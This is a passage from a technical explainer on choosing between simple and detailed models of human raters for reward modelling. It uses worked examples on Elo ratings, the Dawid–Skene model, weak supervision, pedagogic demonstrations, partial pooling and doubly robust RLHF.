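A simple preference model can fail all of these tests and still predict raters' choices better than a more detailed model that replaces it. The detailed model may be closer to how raters choose, but it has more parameters, and a limited dataset gives a less precise estimate of each one.

### Two parts of prediction error

Misspecification error is what would remain with unlimited data, once the model had settled on its pseudo-true value. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For a pair with true choice probability $p$, fitted prediction $\hat p$ and pseudo-true prediction $p^*$,

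$$\text{average of }(\hat p-p)^2\;\approx\;(p^*-p)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)$$

where the average is over the datasets that the developer might have collected.

Suppose 101 responses sit in a circle, and raters prefer each one to the next 50 clockwise 60% of the time. As in the three-response cycle, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to balanced data converges to 50% for every pair, so it is wrong by 10 percentage points. A table with a separate win rate for each pair has no misspecification error, but it has 5,050 numbers to estimate instead of 100. With $k$ comparisons per pair, each estimated win rate in the table has variance $0.24/k$. The variance of a Bradley–Terry estimate is about a fiftieth of that, because the model estimates each response's reward from all 100 pairs that include it.

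| Comparisons per pair | Comparisons per response | Typical error, Bradley–Terry | Typical error, table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 points | 49 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.2 points | 15 points |
| 24 | 2,400 | 10.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10.0 points | 4.9 points |

The table becomes the better choice at about 2,400 comparisons per response. With only five responses in the circle, that threshold would fall to about 58 per response, because there are far fewer pairs. The size of the misspecification matters even more. If raters preferred each response to the next 50 only 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model would be off by 2 percentage points, and the table would need about 610 comparisons for every pair to match the model's accuracy.

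### When Elo beats richer ratings

Games provide a large-scale test of this trade-off. Tang and colleagues, who reported rejecting the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, also ran a prediction contest on the same data. Each rating system had to predict every game before learning its result. Four of the systems work as follows:

- **Elo** keeps one rating per player and predicts with the Bradley–Terry formula. After each game it moves both ratings by a small multiple of the prediction error. If that multiple is 0.1 and a player with a predicted 73% chance wins, the player's rating rises by 0.027 and the opponent's falls by the same amount.
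- **TrueSkill** also keeps one rating per player, but it uses Thurstone's normal curve and tracks how uncertain each rating is.
- **Elo2k** gives each player two lists of numbers, here four in each, and can represent cycles. Elo's ratings are a special case.
- **Pairwise** keeps a table of win rates. It starts each pair as if the two players had already split ten games evenly.

The score is the average log loss, for which a coin flip gets 0.693 and lower is better.

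| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | not reported |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | not reported |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
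| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

The tennis data contain fewer than one game for every hundred pairs of players, so almost every entry in a table of win rates would have no data. Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of card deck, has about 178 games per pair. There, Elo improves on a coin flip by only 0.003, and Elo2k by 0.008.

Differences in model detail probably don't fully explain the results on Go and chess. Elo2k beats Elo clearly on Go and slightly on chess, but TrueSkill beats both models on both games. TrueSkill cannot represent cycles, so its advantage probably comes from better updating. When Tang and colleagues kept only the 480 most active Go players, who average about 2,150 games each, Elo2k ended with a lower loss than Elo.

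A more detailed model may not help even when there is plenty of data. Chatbot Arena has about as many comparisons per pair as Hearthstone, yet Elo2k does no better than Elo on it. Tang and colleagues found that even the best fixed Elo2k parameters, chosen with hindsight, fit the votes hardly any better than the best Elo ratings. With so little misspecification error to remove, even a small estimation error cancels the benefit.

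They explain the results with a split like the one above, dividing a system's total loss into the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight and its regret, the extra loss from having to learn as the games go by. Elo's updates are steps of gradient descent on a convex loss, so its average regret over $T$ games among $N$ players is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$. This bound holds even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong and players' strengths change. Elo2k has a non-convex loss and no comparable guarantee.

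Two features of the contest limit how far its results apply to a developer's own choice. First, the scores average over the whole run, including the early games, which penalises systems that learn slowly. A developer who fits a reward model once, to a complete dataset, cares only about the final loss. Second, Tang and colleagues chose each system's settings after seeing how well they performed, so a developer who has to choose settings beforehand may do worse.

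The contest also measures prediction, and a system that predicts well can still rank players badly. In simulations, systems that predicted better usually put more pairs in the right order. But Tang and colleagues warn against trusting Elo's ranking when matchmaking is uneven, as in the earlier five-player example, where the third-best player got a much higher rating than the second. Matchmaking is normally uneven. Strong players tended to meet strong opponents in seven of the eight datasets, and the correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.57 for Scrabble and 0.37 for Chatbot Arena.

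### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

The same choice comes up when several raters answer the same question, such as whether a response is factually correct, and the developer wants one label. The simplest method is a majority vote. A more detailed method, the Dawid–Skene model (1979), estimates how reliable each rater is.

In its basic form, rater $i$ gives the right answer with the same probability $p_i$ on every item. If the developer knew these probabilities, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the best guess would be a weighted vote in which rater $i$ has weight

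$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0. Since these accuracies are unknown, the usual algorithm alternates between estimating each rater's accuracy from their agreement with the current labels and recalculating the labels with the new weights.

Estimating each rater's accuracy helps a great deal when most raters are careless. Suppose 10 of 100 raters are always right and the other 90 guess. A majority vote then gets about 15% of items wrong. With enough items, the Dawid–Skene model can identify the ten raters who always agree with each other and use only their labels.

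Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that the model's error falls exponentially with the number of raters when its assumptions hold. They also give a counterexample, which they credit to Nihar Shah, where the assumption of one accuracy per rater fails. It has two kinds of item and two equal groups of raters, and each group is right 80% of the time on one kind and guesses on the other.

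Suppose 11 programmers and 11 nurses judge 9,900 answers about code and 100 about medicine. The programmers are right on 79.7% of all items and the nurses on 50.3%. These accuracies give each programmer's vote a weight of 1.37 and each nurse's vote a weight of 0.01, so all 11 nurses together can't outvote one programmer, even on medicine, where the programmers are guessing.

| Raters | Method | Code | Medicine | All items |
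|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Majority vote | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 22 | Dawid–Skene | 98.8% | 50% | 98.3% |
| 202 | Majority vote | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 202 | Dawid–Skene | over 99.99% | 50% | 99.5% |

With 22 raters, the Dawid–Skene model makes far fewer mistakes in total, because ignoring the nurses helps on 99% of the items. With 202 raters, majority vote is almost never wrong, while the Dawid–Skene model still gets half of the medical answers wrong. Gao and Zhou's theorem concerns the second case. As the numbers of raters and items grow, majority vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of raters, but the Dawid–Skene model's doesn't.

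A developer who looked only at overall accuracy with 22 raters would choose the Dawid–Skene model and might never notice the medical answers. Fitting the model separately to each topic would solve the problem in this example, if the developer knows the topics and has enough items in each. Gao and Zhou suggest estimating each rater's area of expertise along with the labels, but they leave open whether this method has any guarantee.

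The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that every question has a right answer. If 80% of raters prefer short responses and 20% consistently prefer long ones, the model treats the minority as nearly always wrong. It gives them negative weights, so their votes for a long response count as evidence for the short one. For questions of taste, this is worse than the ordinary pooling that the model replaces.

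### Adding dependencies between sources

A modeller can also add detail about how judgements relate to each other. In weak supervision, developers replace human labels with many rough rules, such as "a film review containing *great* is positive". A label model estimates each rule's accuracy without seeing true labels, and combines the rules into a probability for each item. The simplest label model assumes that the rules' errors are independent. This is false for a rule about "worth" and another about "not worth", so a modeller may want to model the dependency.

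Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, studied what happens when a modeller adds such terms. Let $\theta$ be the accuracy weights in the independent model, $\mu_1$ the accuracy weights in the model with dependencies, and $\mu_2$ the weights of the dependencies themselves. For any item, the probabilities that the two models give to a label differ by at most

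$$\tfrac12\,\|\mu_1-\theta\|_1+\tfrac14\,\|\mu_2\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If the rules really are independent, this limits the damage from adding dependencies. Suppose the accuracy weights stay the same and each added dependency gets a weight of 0.1. Four of them can then change a label's probability by at most 10 points, while forty can change it by up to 100, so the bound no longer rules anything out. It is a worst case, and the actual change may be much smaller.

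The researchers wrote 135 rules for classifying film reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. They used the true labels to find the dependencies with the most support and added these to the label model in order of strength. They then trained a small neural network on the resulting labels and scored it by ROC-AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one. On the film reviews, the strongest 5 to 15 dependencies improved the score by less than half a point. Adding more than a handful generally lowered the score, by up to 4 points on one dataset and 8 on the other. An automatic method for finding dependencies also did worse than assuming independence.

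Most of these dependencies made sense, and the true labels supported them, so spurious dependencies don't fully explain the result. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the true process is close to independent, and they note that more complex models often need more data. They leave the exact cause to future work. They advise starting with the independent model and keeping a small set of correctly labelled items for comparing label models.

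### Assuming that people are teaching

Demonstrations raise a similar question about people's intentions. Someone who is only doing a task may act differently from someone who knows that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first person literal and the second pedagogic. A robot can likewise interpret behaviour literally or as teaching.

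In their introductory example, a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it may not, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers that probability to one third. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

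| Person | Robot | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | infinite |

The loss in the last row is infinite because a literal person sometimes takes the pavement when grass is allowed, and the pedagogic robot then gives the truth a probability of zero.

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The proof compares each row of the table with the next. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to that person. Milli and Dragan assume that, with a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal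 robot is the best response to a literal person. Reading a teacher literally is therefore never worse than reading a literal person as a teacher. The pedagogic robot still does best when people teach as the model describes.

With real people, however, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even when people were teaching. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 participants moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or penalised. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. The robot had to infer which of eight reward functions was true. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the literal robot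 also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, but that difference wasn't significant.

Part of the reason is that some people who were asked to teach did not do so in the way the model assumed. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in these simulations, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways. This resembles the earlier finding that a wrong assumption about someone's irrationality can do more harm than the irrationality itself.

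Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. To illustrate with their numbers, suppose three users want short answers and six want long ones. Two of the first group click "shorter", four of the second click "longer", and the other three users do nothing. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second model wrongly assumes that people who want long answers do nothing two thirds of the time, so the data are only a quarter as likely under it as under the first.

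Both models start from a 50–50 prior on what each of the three silent users wants. The exact model leaves each probability at 50%, so it gives the three true answers a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. The wrong model gives each silent user a 2/3 probability of wanting long answers, so its joint probability is $\tfrac13\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac23$, or 0.148. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the conclusion.) The wrong model does better because its error offsets the error in the 50–50 prior, since two thirds of the users want long answers. Correcting one part of a misspecified model can therefore make the whole worse if another part stays wrong.

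### Moving each rater partway towards the group

A developer who knows who gave each rating doesn't have to choose between one model for everyone and a separate model for each person. Partial pooling blends the two. For rater $j$,

$$\text{estimate}_j=\omega_j\times\text{own estimate}+(1-\omega_j)\times\text{group estimate},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate. Raters with little data stay close to the group, and those with a lot of data keep their own estimate.

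Suppose raters' average scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 10, and each rater's individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 around that rater's average. The last three columns give the typical error in estimating a rater's average.

| Ratings from this person | Weight on own average | Group average | Own average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 20 | 8.9 |
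| 4 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 36 | 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The blend is best in every row, but this calculation supposes that the developer knows both variances.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the idea to reward models. Raters use a 0–100 scale differently, so the method fits a line for each person to predict their ratings from the reward model's scores. It then shrinks each line's slope and offset towards the group average, without retraining the reward model. On PRISM, with 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a held-out rating was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 with shrunken ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting separate lines.

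Shrinkage matters more for raters with little data. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the group's single line, while shrunken lines beat it from five. At around three ratings, shrunken lines did worse than the group's line, presumably because the estimates used for shrinkage were too rough. Raj recommends using the group's line until a rater has given five ratings.

If the slope is positive, the correction can't change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. An offset cancels when the same person rates both responses, so most of the gain is in predicting ratings and wouldn't affect the reward gaps that matter for training a policy.

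The method also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It moves estimates furthest towards the group for people who give few ratings, and Raj points out that these people may come disproportionately from under-represented populations. On another dataset, where the groups were prompts instead of people, the method greatly increased the error with two of four base models. On a dataset of ordered preference categories, a formula for forecasting the benefit predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. The formula assumes that differences between raters are normally distributed, which seems to be untrue of that dataset.

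### Using a detailed model without depending on it

A detailed model can also supplement the simple one. This resembles the earlier correction of a chatbot's win rate, where a classifier predicted every result and a random sample of real votes corrected its errors.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply it to RLHF and DPO. They fit a flexible auxiliary model of raters' choices first. Then they fit the ordinary reward model or policy with a modified loss. Let $\ell$ be its usual loss on a recorded choice, and $\tilde\ell$ the loss it would have on average if the rater chose as the auxiliary model predicts. The new loss is

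$$\text{average over the data of }(\ell-\tilde\ell)\;+\;\text{average over new pairs of }\tilde\ell$$

where the new pairs come from the reference policy and need no human judgement. If the reference policy also produced the responses in the data, the two $\tilde\ell$ terms cancel on average, however bad the auxiliary model is. If the auxiliary model is good, subtracting $\tilde\ell$ removes much of the sampling noise.

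Statisticians call an estimator doubly robust if it remains valid when either of two models is right. Ye and colleagues prove this property only for the case where the ordinary reward model is correctly specified. In that case, their method recovers the right parameters if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is correct. When the reward model is misspecified and the reference policy is known, the method converges to the same pseudo-true value as before with less variance, so it reduces estimation error but not misspecification error. In the joke example, the fitted reward would still be about +0.05, but reaching it would take fewer comparisons.

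In Ye and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated the new method's responses above DPO's about 80% of the time on Anthropic's dialogue data. This large gain may not come from lower variance alone. The responses in that dataset were not sampled from the reference policy, so the two terms cancel only to the extent that the policy imitates their source. Any mismatch would let the auxiliary model shift the target as well as reduce variance, which could help or hurt. The gains on a summarisation task were modest, and the researchers suggest a poor match between the reference policy and the data as the likely reason.

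Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, use the same correction to reduce the number of labels needed. They train a simple model to imitate each rater, predict how everyone would vote on a new item, and ask a random sample of the real raters. If each rater has probability $\pi$ of being asked, the method divides the difference between the sampled raters' real and predicted votes by $\pi$ and adds the result to the prediction.

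Suppose 60 of 100 raters would vote yes, each always votes the same way, and the developer asks each with probability 10%. Estimating the yes share from the real votes alone, by dividing the number of yes votes collected by 0.1, gives a standard error of 23 points. If the imitated votes are right for 90 of the 100 raters, the corrected estimate, which uses the real votes to adjust for errors in the imitated ones, has a standard error of 9.5 points. The corrected estimate is unbiased even when the imitations are poor, but better imitations reduce its variance further.

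The estimate is unbiased for the score that all the raters would have produced, which may be wrong. With Dawid–Skene weights from the medical example, it would accurately estimate a weighted vote that is right half the time. Liu and Wang also report that 0.1 real labels per item were often enough to nearly match the accuracy of asking every rater. At that rate, at least nine items in ten get no real label. Their method accepts the imitated vote wherever its confidence appears high, and the guarantee doesn't cover those items.

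### A procedure for choosing

The steps below assume that the developer can hold out judgements that resemble the intended use, and that these judgements are enough to determine what the developer wants to know. The steps wouldn't help with the joke's mean utility, because no number of anonymous votes can determine it.

1. Hold out data to match the purpose. A random sample of comparisons is enough for predicting more comparisons of the same kind. For ranking, the held-out set should include pairs that raters never compared in the training data. For serving new people, it should contain all the answers from some raters. If a rare topic matters as much as medicine did in the example, score it separately.
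2. Fit both models to the same training data and compare their held-out losses, with standard errors grouped by rater. As a rough guide for large samples and maximum likelihood without penalties, each extra parameter adds $1/(2n)$ to the average log loss on new comparisons. With 50,000 comparisons, 1,000 extra parameters cost 0.01. That is worth paying only if they correct errors of about 7 percentage points on typical close pairs.
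3. Refit both models on a quarter and on half of the data. If the detailed model is behind but catching up, more data may reverse the choice. If both losses have levelled off, more data of the same kind probably won't.
4. If the detailed model loses because it has many raters or topics with few judgements each, try partial pooling before rejecting it. This requires knowing which rater or topic each judgement belongs to. Check whose predictions get worse as well as the average.
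5. If the aim is to infer a reward or a correct label, test both models on some cases where the answer is known, such as responses that experts have checked. Without such cases, better prediction of raters' choices is only weak evidence of better inference.
6. If the simple model's target is acceptable but its estimates are too noisy, use the detailed model as an auxiliary and correct it with real judgements. This requires knowing how the responses or raters were sampled, and giving each a reasonable chance of selection.
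7. If the two models remain tied, keep the simple one, since its pseudo-true value is usually easier to work out and check.
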